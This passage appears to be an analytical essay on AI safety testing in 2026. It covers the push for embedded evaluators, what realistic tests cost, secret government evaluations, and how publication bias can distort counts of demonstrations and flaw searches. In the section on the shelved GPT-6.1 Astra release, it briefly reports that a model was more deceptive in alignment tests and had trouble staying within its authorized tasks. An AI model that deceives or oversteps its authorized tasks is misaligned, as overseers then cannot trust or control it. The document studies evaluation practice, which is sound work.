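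AI companies responded quickly to the incidents. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on August 18 it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. According to Cotra, Anthropic also reported slowing some training to improve safety. Few of the 179 serious warnings in the Belfer Center's study led to public action this substantial. This fits Richard Ngo's expectation that small accidents would prompt more action than evaluations.

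Outside evaluators concluded that they should start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, which nobody can examine by asking a chatbot questions. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies agreed. But the argument about timing is hard to dispute, and Majumdar and colleagues made a similar one in 2025.

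Realistic tests are also expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator says his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to test responsibly whether a model can exploit them. Ten would cost up to $1 million before anyone ran the model. An AI company told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper for the tester but would shift the risk to strangers.

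### A release that OpenAI stopped

The best recent evidence against a drift toward visible demonstrations is OpenAI's decision to call off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, a safety chief at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

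These were internal tests with no audience, and they stopped a product that OpenAI had planned to sell. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined had done that. The case also counts against their suggestion that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, or at least shows that the conflict of interest doesn't always prevent them from doing so.

OpenAI may have gained something from the publicity, since a company that cancels a release looks responsible. But it also gave up sales and admitted that its model had serious problems, so it sacrificed a lot for any gain in reputation. OpenAI had been under heavy scrutiny since July, and X-Risk Daily reports that the company had already delayed a release in August, citing a safety review. So we can't tell whether the same test results would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra a year earlier.

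We also can't tell how often this happens, because a company can drop a weak model before outsiders hear of it or release a model despite worrying results that it never publishes. The shelving shows that private testing can still determine what a company sells. To show whether its influence has grown or shrunk, we would need yearly records of which releases testers recommended stopping and what managers did about each one.

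### Tests that leave no public record

Governments also test models without publishing what they find. In the United States, officials were using a secret framework in 2026 to evaluate which advanced models companies could release. The group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the government handed over 132 pages in September, but describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. Secrecy can be justified, because a detailed report on how to misuse a model would help people misuse it, but it also means that a count of published tests will leave out these government tests.

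Missing tests can create the appearance of drift. Suppose testers run 100 demonstrations and 900 searches for flaws in each of two years. They publish 80 of the demonstrations both times, since a demonstration needs an audience. But as models get more dangerous, they publish fewer of the searches:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations run | 100 | 100 |
| Searches run | 900 | 900 |
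| Demonstrations published | 80 | 80 |
| Searches published | 90 | 45 |
| Demonstrations as a share of published tests | 47% | 64% |

A reader of the published reports would conclude that demonstrations had grown from under half of all testing to nearly two-thirds, when their true share was 10% throughout. The opposite error is also possible. If companies began publishing more of their routine searches, perhaps because a law required it, demonstrations could take up a growing share of testers' time while their share of published reports fell.

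Feffer and colleagues' survey and the Belfer Center's study both count published work, not hours or budgets, so neither shows how much time or money testers spend on each kind of test. A better measure would record why testers ran each test and how long it took, including the tests they kept private. Feffer and colleagues already suggest asking before an exercise whether it is meant to illustrate a handful of possible flaws, look for a broad range of them, or assess the risk of a specific one. These purposes correspond roughly to demonstration, bug-finding and measurement. Evaluators who work inside an AI company could ask its test teams the same question every year and publish only the totals, which would reveal very little about how to build or attack a model.
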